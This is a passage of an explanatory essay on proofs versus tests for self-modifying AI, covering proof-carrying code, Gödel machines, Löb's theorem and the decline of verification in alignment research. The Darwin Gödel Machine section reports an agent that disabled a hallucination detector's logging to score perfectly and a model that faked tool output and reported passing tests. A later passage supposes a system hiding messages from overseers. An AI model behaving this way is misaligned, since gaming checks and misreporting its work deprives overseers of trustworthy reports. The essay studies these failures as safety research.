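- r + 8 and r + 8 − 8 are readable.
- If the word at r + 8 − 8 is not zero, r + 8 is writable.

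The main step in the proof is showing that r + 8 − 8 = r, since the policy already grants the access that remains. The processor's arithmetic returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the equation holds only if r is a valid 64-bit value. The policy also includes this condition. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

If someone tampers with the code on the way, its condition will probably change, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the altered code still passes the check, it is safe too. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the producer or its tools. According to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient has to trust only the proof checker and the soundness of the policy. The checker in the 1996 system was about five pages of C. The policy deserves more suspicion because it includes a model of the processor and a list of axioms, and a false axiom is as dangerous here as it was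 in Certigrad.

### What the packet filters showed

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. They wrote four in assembly language and optimised them by hand.

| Messages the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
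| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the theorem prover ran without help, finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula and Lee called their prover a toy, so a better one would have narrowed the gap, but some gap is normal because only the prover has to search for a proof.

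The filters also ran about ten times faster than filters in the standard system, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran. After 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the test network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

None of these filters contains a loop. For a 39-instruction routine with a loop, the researchers had to write the invariant by hand, although checking the proof took only 3.6 milliseconds. They considered such invariants the main obstacle to finding proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, though this had not happened in their examples. Necula points out that slow proving, even with a person's help, has to be done only once and can be done away from the recipient.

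The policy for the filters restricted which memory they could read and write, protected certain registers and prohibited backward jumps, which ensured that every filter would finish. It did not require a filter to select the right packets, so one that discarded every packet would have passed.

### Applying the method to self-modification

In a self-modifying system, the producer is the part that proposes changes, and the recipient is a small fixed program that installs them. The producer can be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting it.

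If the first version satisfies the policy and the checker accepts only successors that satisfy it, the hundredth version satisfies it too. Showing this takes a hundred proofs and a hundred short checks, instead of millions of trials for each version. The argument does not cover changes to the checker itself, which raise the problem of self-trust that Russell and colleagues described in 2015.

Someone still has to decide what the policy should require. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the summary of Ramana Kumar's grant, states that a robust and beneficial agent should modify itself only if it knows that the change is an improvement, and that at a minimum it must be able to trust its modified self to take only safe actions. This minimum is much closer than the full requirement to what Necula and Lee achieved, because a program can be safe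 without being better than the one it replaces.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design that requires a proof for every change a system makes to itself is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines* while at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory. A 2015 grant project at the same laboratory argued against proofs of this kind.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Both belong to the code that the machine may rewrite. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and whatever the designers assume about the environment. The search program generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it proves a theorem of the form

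u(switch now) > u(do not switch).

Here u is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, taking into account the time spent computing. The machine then carries out the rewrite.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the theorem has to compare the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Suppose one rewrite would gain 5 units of reward but delete the search program, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite worth 20. As long as its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that switching is better, because continuing to search would earn more. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial search method.

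He also notes that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, because by Gödel's theorem some true statements have no proof in its formal system. In practice, it also has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove in time.

Time is the more serious limit. The initial search tries short proof-generating programs first and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the shortest suitable program uses 30 of them, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as that program would alone. At a billion steps per second, this is about 30 trillion years even if the program needs only one step. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also rewrite its search program, but it must first find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

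He also describes a weaker version, with ≥ in place of > in the theorem, in which the machine accepts a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite will not make things worse. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) uses a similar condition in its design for agents in a simulated world called Botworld. A complicated, untrusted program suggests an action, along with a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A simple verifier checks the proof and outputs the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not.

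The weaker condition allows harmless changes of unknown value, and tests could then show which of them are useful. But both conditions need a formal definition of "worse", which requires a utility function and a model of the environment. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the search for proofs. This change would be correct according to the axioms, but if the axioms were wrong, the machine would have lost its means of finding a better program.

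### A faster search routine and a new set of weights

How feasible a proof is depends on the kind of change. Suppose a system searches a sorted list of a million entries from the beginning, which can take a million comparisons. It proposes a routine that compares the entry it is looking for with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes at most 20 comparisons.

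The specification requires the new routine to return the same answer as the old one for every sorted list without repeats and every possible entry. The proof uses one invariant, which is that if the entry is in the list, it is in the part not yet discarded. This is true at the start, and every comparison preserves it because the list is sorted.

The old routine works on unsorted lists but the new one fails on them, so the system must also prove that the rest of its program always supplies a sorted list. Tests that happened to use only sorted lists would not reveal this failure.

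It is also fairly easy to prove that such a change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof search. Making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating how much it helps.

If the system proposes new weights for its neural network, it can't use the same specification, because a network that gave the same answer as the old one to every input would be no better. New weights are useful only where they change the answer, so the specification would have to define which answer is better. Nobody has such a definition for recognising pedestrians or writing harmless replies.

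Proving a property that people can define, such as local robustness, doesn't show that a change is good, because a robust network can still be wrong. Proving compliance with a memory policy like Necula and Lee's shows even less. A program reads weights only as numbers, so if it handles memory safely, it does so with any weights, and the proof would hold for the best and the worst alike. Kumar and Fallenstein judged in 2017 that proofs about AI were premature in general because the specifications were still unclear.

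Many changes fall between these two cases. A new file-search tool for a language model, for example, is ordinary code, and a proof could show that it searches correctly. But whether the tool helps depends on how the model uses it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

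This was one of their reasons for replacing proof with tests. They argue that proving a change will be beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, calls the original requirement an "impractical assumption" in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agents can change this code but not the model's weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks.

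A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent, because its score only affects how often the system develops it further. The rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive are fixed.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

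| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with another model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The useful changes included editing parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The last four rows are good evidence that most of the gains are real, because the system had not optimised the agents for those conditions. The small gain in the last row suggests that some changes suited only one benchmark.

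The tests are too small to judge every change separately. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance can move a score by about 7 points either way. Most agents faced 60 or fewer tasks, and at 60 the margin is about 13 points. Tests of this size also can't rule out rare failures. Even 200 successes out of 200 would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent fails in fewer than about 1.5% of similar tasks.

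Testing allowed two changes that lowered the score on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, before later changes raised the score to a new high. A rule that every new version must score at least as well as its parent would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could in principle accept such a change, because its utility function counts later benefits, but it would first have to prove that those benefits would follow.

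### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the agents. With long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like tool use without running the tools. It would write out a test command and a report that all the tests had passed. Sakana AI adds that the agent later took such reports as evidence that its changes worked.

To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever it used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding such imitation and one for using tools throughout.

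After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had been told to leave the markers alone but removed the code that wrote them. The detector then found nothing, even though the model could still invent tool results.

The agents could not see the detector's code in this case, and Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more common when agents could see it. The researchers discovered this case because the archive records every change. That worked for an edit of a few lines, but it relies on someone reading and understanding the changes.

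Nobody could have proved that the agent no longer invents results, because that depends on the language model. But "every tool call writes a marker to the log" is a statement about ordinary code. The change made that statement false, so a checker that required a proof of it would have rejected the change. It would be simpler to keep the logging code where the agent can't edit it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest a part of the system that can't be modified and can evaluate and halt the rest.

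Their argument against requiring a proof that a change is beneficial is therefore convincing, but it doesn't apply to narrower claims. A system could use tests to decide whether a change is useful and still require a proof that the change leaves the logging intact or writes only to permitted files. Such proofs would be harder than those for packet filters, because agents are larger programs that contain loops and are written in a language that lets a running program replace its own functions.

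### Later self-improving agents

Later work has mostly extended what agents can change and how a system chooses among agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the original Gödel machine by evaluating an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

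The Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for modifying itself is fixed, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can edit theirs. A later change could therefore remove any safeguard inside that procedure. The same is true of a proof requirement, unless the checker stays outside the code that the agent can edit.

Zhang and colleagues hope that future versions will rewrite their own training scripts, which would also change the language model. A proof could then cover the script, much as Certigrad's theorem covers its gradient algorithm, but the decision to adopt the resulting weights would still depend on tests.

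## Can an agent prove that a successor as strong as itself is safe?

A small checker can approve any number of new versions of a program, as long as the checker itself never changes. The 2015 priorities raised a harder case, in which an agent decides for itself whether to build a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. They cited work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and by the mathematician Nik Weaver.

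### Why the agent has to trust its successor's proofs

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with a new version. Suppose it acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action leaves the file intact. Its proposed successor follows the same rule. The natural argument for approving the successor has three steps:

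1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can't avoid this argument by checking the successor's actions one by one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an agent that could work out in advance everything its successor would do would already be as capable as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, which requires step 2, and T cannot prove step 2.

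### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It applies to any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Here φ stands for any statement:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

One can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

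1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T′. T′ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then T′ is consistent, because any contradiction that followed from "φ is false" would amount to a proof of φ in T. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. So "φ is false" does lead to a contradiction, and T proves φ.

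Step 2 of the agent's argument requires T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ about safety. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every such statement, including "overwriting the file is safe". If T proved this principle for all statements, it would also prove 0 = 1. T can consistently prove the principle only for statements it already proves, which doesn't help an agent that can't examine each action in advance.

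The theorem limits only what the agent can prove within its own system. It does not imply that the successor is dangerous, or that people have no grounds for trusting it.

### Knowing that a proof exists

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the difficulty arises even when the second machine only proves theorems. Suppose a machine may act only once it has established a statement A. It builds a second machine that reasons in the same formal system, and the second machine reports that it has proved A. The first machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already predict that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the first machine can never act.

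Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A is an easy but incomplete repair. The machine might prove only that A is either true or provable, without being able to tell which. Or it might prove that every case of a general rule is provable without being able to prove the rule.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include the step from a statement A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse, which keeps Löb's theorem from applying. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the machine act whenever A is assertible. He also proves, from outside the system, that if the original axioms are true statements of arithmetic, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

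This solves the problem for the assistant. The problem is harder for a successor that acts, because the first agent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once.

### A series of weaker systems

One partial solution uses a series of formal systems in place of one. In the version that Kumar and Fallenstein present, the series begins

T₁₀₀ proves: if T₉₉ proves φ, then φ.
T₉₉ proves: if T₉₈ proves φ, then φ.

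One can build the series from the bottom, starting with an ordinary system T₀. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because each system asserts only the soundness of weaker ones. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉.

After a hundred rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Each generation can also prove a little less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only allows more rewrites before the agent reaches T₀. Logicians have extended such series beyond all the finite numbers, but any descent through them still ends after finitely many steps.

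Weaver proposes a countdown that never ends. Each agent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal "assertible to degree κ", meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ times. The first agent uses κ₁, the second κ₂, and each number is one larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but the axioms for these numbers are consistent, because any finite set of the axioms is true of some ordinary countdown. Each agent can then approve the next. But κ₁ has no definite value, so it is hard to judge what this guarantees about the world. Weaver calls his solution nonstandard and thinks the problem, as posed, is unlikely to have a standard one.

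### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised, keeps the countdown but leaves its starting point open. Kumar and Fallenstein's formula for it, written out in words, is

Tκ₊₁ proves: for every n, if Tκ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

The operating system shows how this works. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely through t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t "strongly inaccessible cardinals", each larger than the last. These are infinities so large that the usual operations of set theory can't reach them from anything smaller. To install v, the system demands a proof that

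for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if such a proof exists, then

for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

To show that the original system stays safe through three updates, it is enough to show that it is safe until its first update and that every version it may install stays safe through two more. Any such version v comes with the required proof, so L(3) implies Safe(2, v). The proof for v can use the same step, with L(2), to show that the next version stays safe through one more update, and so on. Each generation uses up one level of the assumption but also has one fewer update to cover. Because the requirement holds for every t, nobody has to fix the number of updates in advance, and all the versions can use the same formal system.

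The guarantee depends on the assumption that L(t) is true for every t. The usual axioms of set theory can't prove this, but it follows from the existence of a "Mahlo cardinal", an assumption that set theorists often study. If the assumption that L(t) is always true were contradictory, the guarantee would be worthless. Some extra assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's theorem shows that such a system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

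Self-trust also creates a risk of endless delay. Suppose an agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that it can leave the button alone, because its successor will act only on a proof that someone will press it. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. *Vingean Reflection*, notes on the open problems after a MIRI workshop, says the existing solutions handle both this "procrastination paradox" and the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but are "by no means satisfactory". It adds that their remaining flaws are harder to see because they pass the known tests.

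### The attempt to build such an agent

Ramana Kumar received a $36,750 grant to put these solutions into software. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), he and his collaborators had already used the proof assistant HOL4 to define what it means for a statement to be provable in HOL, the logic on which HOL4 is based. He and Fallenstein then wrote about 1,800 lines of code that produce proofs of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", given a large enough cardinal.

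The next step was an agent in Botworld, a simulation in which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. The agent had to be able to turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same overall design, where "safe" could mean that a certain robot survives. An untrusted suggester would propose the agent's actions, and a trusted verifier would check the proofs.

| Part of the project | State in early 2017 |
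|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation | available |
| Candle, a theorem prover meant to verify itself | in progress |
| Rules of Botworld, written in formal logic | done |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | done |
| Proof that the design is correct | partial |
| Library for model polymorphism | in progress |

Most of the difficulties that Kumar and Fallenstein describe are practical. The verifier has to run a suggester that may be a new program, but running newly created code in a verified way was still a research problem, so they pasted the suggester's code into the verifier's program. The suggester's proofs also had to contain a complete internal copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, and the existing software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. They started a faster version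 that states definitions as axioms wherever possible, which means more has to be trusted without proof.

They concluded that building the agent looked possible but would take more work than expected. They estimated 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that the prerequisites had required. By comparison, the part of the original seL4 proof specific to that kernel took 11 person-years and covered software that people use, while the agent would operate in a toy world. The estimated work was also far more than the grant could pay for.

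Nobody seems to have published a finished agent. In a reply to reviewers that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said it had been looking for a researcher to work full-time on similar problems in another family of logics. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach built on some of the groundwork, Candle's formal description of HOL, to prove that an extended version of the logic is consistent.

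### Would real systems reason this way?

Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, in an abstract that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces. They studied proof-based agents because formal proof was the best available model of reasoning about a system without predicting its behaviour in detail.

Soares and Fallenstein give the further reason that people use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. They say an AI system might do the same for changes to itself, even if it relied on looser reasoning for everything else.

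Critics object that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without proving anything. But people don't rewrite their own minds a billion times. Keeping the total risk from a billion changes near 1% requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change, and ordinary judgement can't establish that a risk is so low. This reply is convincing only for a system that makes an enormous number of changes, any of which could be disastrous.

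Current systems that modify themselves rely on tests rather than proofs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes one that keeps the underlying language model frozen and changes only a small add-on and the surrounding code. Each change must pass a statistical test, and the total chance of error across all changes is capped. To stay under a 5% cap, for example, the system could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous figure on each later one. This approach doesn't require the system to trust its own reasoning, but by the 30th change the allowed chance of error would be about 5 in 100 billion, and the test would need much more data.

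### Löb's theorem as a tool

Limits on computing time don't remove the obstacle. A 2016 paper by Andrew Critch proves versions of Löb's and Gödel's theorems for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, lists the paper among the results of a separate $250,000 grant to MIRI.

Critch used his version to show that programs can establish trust in each other. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, and refuse otherwise. If a proof exists that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. This is provable from their code, so "both cooperate" satisfies the condition in Löb's theorem and is therefore provable. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

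*A simple model of the Löbstacle* applies the same trick to a line of agents that all use one formal system. Each agent can quit, continue the line or "explode", which is disastrous. The agents consider these actions in a fixed order, looking for proofs about the value of each. If they consider quitting and continuing first, Löb's theorem lets each agent trust the next. If they have to consider exploding earlier, they lose this trust, because an agent can't rule out that its system is inconsistent, and in an inconsistent system its successor would find a proof in favour of whatever it considered first. The post concludes that safety arguments that depend on the order of a search are not robust.

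### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities might avoid the problems it causes. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. Two years later, a group led by Scott Garrabrant at MIRI found a method that does much better, called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, often giving a provable statement a high probability long before anyone could find the proof.

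*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contains a theorem about what such an algorithm learns about itself. Suppose the algorithm gives some statement a probability of 0.7. As it keeps running, it will assign a probability approaching 1 to the claim that its own probability for that statement is between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem does not cover cases where the probability is extremely close to one of those limits.

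That small gap avoids paradox. An example is the sentence "the algorithm gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the probability were clearly below 0.5, the algorithm would detect that the sentence is true and raise the probability. If it were clearly above 0.5, the sentence would be false and the algorithm would lower the probability. The probability therefore settles very close to 0.5, where the algorithm can't reliably determine whether it is above or below.

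Revathi Kumar reports that the algorithm also learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 99%, it already gives that statement about 99%. This is close to the principle that Löb's theorem rules out for T, but it is approximate and never reaches certainty.

The result is encouraging for approving successors, but limited. It describes what happens eventually, but not how soon, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The algorithm learns to trust later stages of itself, but a successor may have a different design. Also, 99% confidence is too low for a long line of successors. If each of a hundred has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%. Kumar and Fallenstein listed a design that supports logical induction among the things still to be invented.

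### Keeping the checker fixed

The strongest practical objection is that the proof checker doesn't have to change. Fallenstein and Kumar describe this option for their operating system. Each replacement would require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and a simple comparison showing that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. People then need to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its logic proves only true statements. They can do this from outside the system, where Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

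*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* tries to give the agent itself this outside view. The post argues that any agent that acts on proofs in a logic L already takes L to be reliable, even though L can't prove it, and so should accept proofs in L from anyone. One objection is that writing this belief into the agent's reasoning creates a stronger logic, L′, which can prove that L is reliable but not that L′ is. The agent would again be unable to prove that a successor reasoning in L′ is safe, as in the descending series.

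A fixed checker has a drawback too, because the agents can never improve their basic logic. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* who proposed the idea asked whether this limit was too severe. For most engineering it probably isn't, because a faster program or a better way of finding proofs needs no new axioms. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research on the subject, another reader favoured designs with a "fixed meta level" for similar reasons, and thought the obstacle mattered mainly for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

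The checker doesn't even have to stay exactly the same. Fallenstein and Kumar mention Milawa, a theorem prover that lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the new one accepts nothing the old one couldn't have proved. A replacement can be faster but not stronger, so the question of self-trust doesn't arise. A small project on Reservoir, an index of software for the proof assistant Lean, extends a simple theory that can't prove its own consistency to a stronger one that can prove the simple theory consistent. Lean checks that the extension is sound, which is possible because Lean is stronger than both theories. By Gödel's theorem, Lean could not verify a theory as strong as Lean in the same way.

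A fixed checker also controls only the program it guards. An agent with access to other computers could write a new agent and run it there without a checker. The safety rule would have to forbid this or treat it as a replacement, and then someone would have to specify which of the programs an agent writes count as successors.

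## Why did alignment researchers give formal verification less weight after 2017?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Formal verification was a small part of this field both before and after 2017, so the evidence for a decline is weak. The evidence about why alignment researchers preferred other methods is better.

### Was there a decline?

In their 2014 agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out mainly because "a vibrant community" was already studying it. They preferred topics that few people worked on and that ordinary AI research might never solve. They still wanted rigour, arguing that testing and intuition were not enough when the stakes were so high.

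Two agendas from 2016 gave verification even less space. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers five problems related to accidents in machine learning, with approaches that researchers could test by experiment. It mentions formal verification only in a review of neighbouring fields, where it calls the method "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. It also says there that researchers verified the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system. This overstates the ACAS X result, which covered a model of the system and revealed conflicts with the real one.

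*Concrete Problems* does borrow some ideas from formal methods. Most learning systems are implicitly guaranteed to work well only if the data they meet in use resemble their training data. The paper suggests replacing this with weaker conditions that are easier to check. For example, a system could optimise its performance on condition that a known, cautious policy can always bring it back to a safe region, which is close to what a shield does. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme funded both work on proofs and, through its support for co-author Paul Christiano, this agenda, which put experiments first.

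The other agenda, MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), lists eight research topics, none of which is verification. It cites Pulina and Tacchella's early verifier once, in a passage on making neural networks easier to understand.

Funding records are no clearer. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the 2015 grants, to which it had contributed $1,186,000. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the 2015 priorities and now worked for Open Philanthropy, considered four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues thought nine others were promising enough that they might have funded them directly. The review does not name most of the projects or mention formal verification, so it does not show that Open Philanthropy had turned against it.

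The review does record a growing concern about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. That concern could apply to an established field such as verification, but it could apply equally to many others. There was also little verification funding to cut, since the three verification projects had received only about 5% of the money.

Formal verification remained on research agendas after 2017. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists formal verification of machine-learning systems as its third research direction. It predicts that demand for rigorous formal arguments will grow as AI systems become more powerful. It also proposes keeping some of the formal requirements secret from the developers. If the finished system satisfies requirements its developers never saw, that is evidence about the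 quality of both the system and their design process.

Verification of neural networks also grew quickly in these years, mostly outside alignment research. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. The group trained networks with interval bounds, the simplest kind of bound propagation, and found that this method worked much better than researchers had believed. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it reduced the provable error rate, the highest error rate that permitted changes to the images could cause. The group also built a sound but incomplete verifier and began to extend it to generative models and to specifications other than robustness. The annual competition for neural network verifiers started a year later.

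Specialists in formal methods had set out their own programme in 2016. In it, Seshia and colleagues used "formal verification" for any technique that draws on formal methods, including methods based on simulation, which carmakers already used.

A few agendas and one funder's review are weak evidence about a whole field, but they suggest that alignment researchers had always left most of this work to others and continued to do so until proposals such as *Provably safe systems* (2023) revived their interest. If so, the question is why they did not give verification more weight as concern about AI grew.

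### Specifications were missing

Even Ramana Kumar, who had a grant to apply formal verification to AI, had doubts about it. In slides for a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, Kumar and Fallenstein wrote: "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear." In the next line they added that highly reliable systems would need a formal argument. So they thought specifications should come before proofs, and they ended the slides with an appeal for specifications.

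They also suggested how to look for them, using seL4 as a model. "Secure" is a vague requirement, but an argument about the kernel's architecture can reduce it to the precise requirement that the code match its specification. If someone designed an AI system so that a similar argument applied, a requirement such as "safe" might also reduce to something provable.

Results since then support this explanation. Verifiers have done well on aircraft advisory systems and power grids, where people can write down what they want, but nobody has a specification for honesty that a verifier could use. However, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* had already described this difficulty in 2015, so it explains the continued low interest better than any fall in interest.

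Some researchers hoped to get strong guarantees without writing a specification. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and discussed KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every rule that fits the evidence so far. It answers only when all these rules agree, and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose the learner starts with N possible rules, one of which is right, and the person always answers correctly. The learner asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so each answer rules out at least one of them. The learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. This is an excellent guarantee with ten rules, but a neural network has so many possible settings that the limit on questions is useless. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules,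 and that the guarantee fails if none of the rules is right.

### Networks outgrew the verifiers

The second obstacle was the size of the systems to be verified. Even Kohli and colleagues, who had a strong interest in verification, wrote that its methods "do not easily scale to modern deep learning systems".

This problem got worse after 2017. The verifiers were improving, but by 2020 they were still far from being able to verify the largest language models. Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable systems therefore had less reason each year to choose verification.

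*ARCHES* treats the difficulty of scaling verification to deep networks as a reason to do more research, arguing that methods that scale could be very valuable. Whether more research is the right response depends largely on whether the methods can catch up before people need them, and the competition results give little reason to expect this for large language models.

### Human judgement took the place of a formula

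Language models made training with human feedback more attractive. In the usual method, people compare or rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training rewards the system for outputs that the second model scores highly. People need to be able to recognise a good reply, but they don't have to define one.

Taylor and colleagues were already discussing this kind of training in 2016, along with its main weakness. If a system writes novels and people rate them, the system may copy an existing novel and the readers may not notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. In another of their examples, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the smallest details of the colours, where a normal picture would contain random noise. An overseer without the key cannot distinguish the messages from noise, however intelligent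 it is.

When nobody can write a specification, human feedback relies on people's judgements instead, and those may be wrong. Formal verification is no better in these cases, because a verifier would need a formal definition of a concept such as plagiarism.

This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is limited. The best sign comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities that drew its initial list of topics mainly from a review of the safety of large language models. Safety research on other kinds of system, including robots and machine vision, where verification has had many of its successes, made up one of 20 categories. None of the four topics in that category received enough ratings for a score.

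### Testing was cheaper

Experiments also gave quicker results. DeepMind's group built programs that search for situations in which a reinforcement learner fails. According to Kohli and colleagues, these programs took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Some agents navigated simulated mazes as well as people on average, but failed completely in a few surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes.

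*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* applied the same idea to text. One model generated continuations of a passage, and a classifier rejected those in which someone gets injured. People used a software tool to help them look for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier further on these failures.

This kind of search works on networks of any size and needs only a way to recognise a failure. It may miss some failures, though, and Kohli and colleagues themselves stressed that no amount of testing gives a formal guarantee. Testing is a good way to find faults because it takes little effort, but it does not replace proof where a single failure would be catastrophic, the case that worried many alignment researchers most.

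### Three ways to prepare for the worst case

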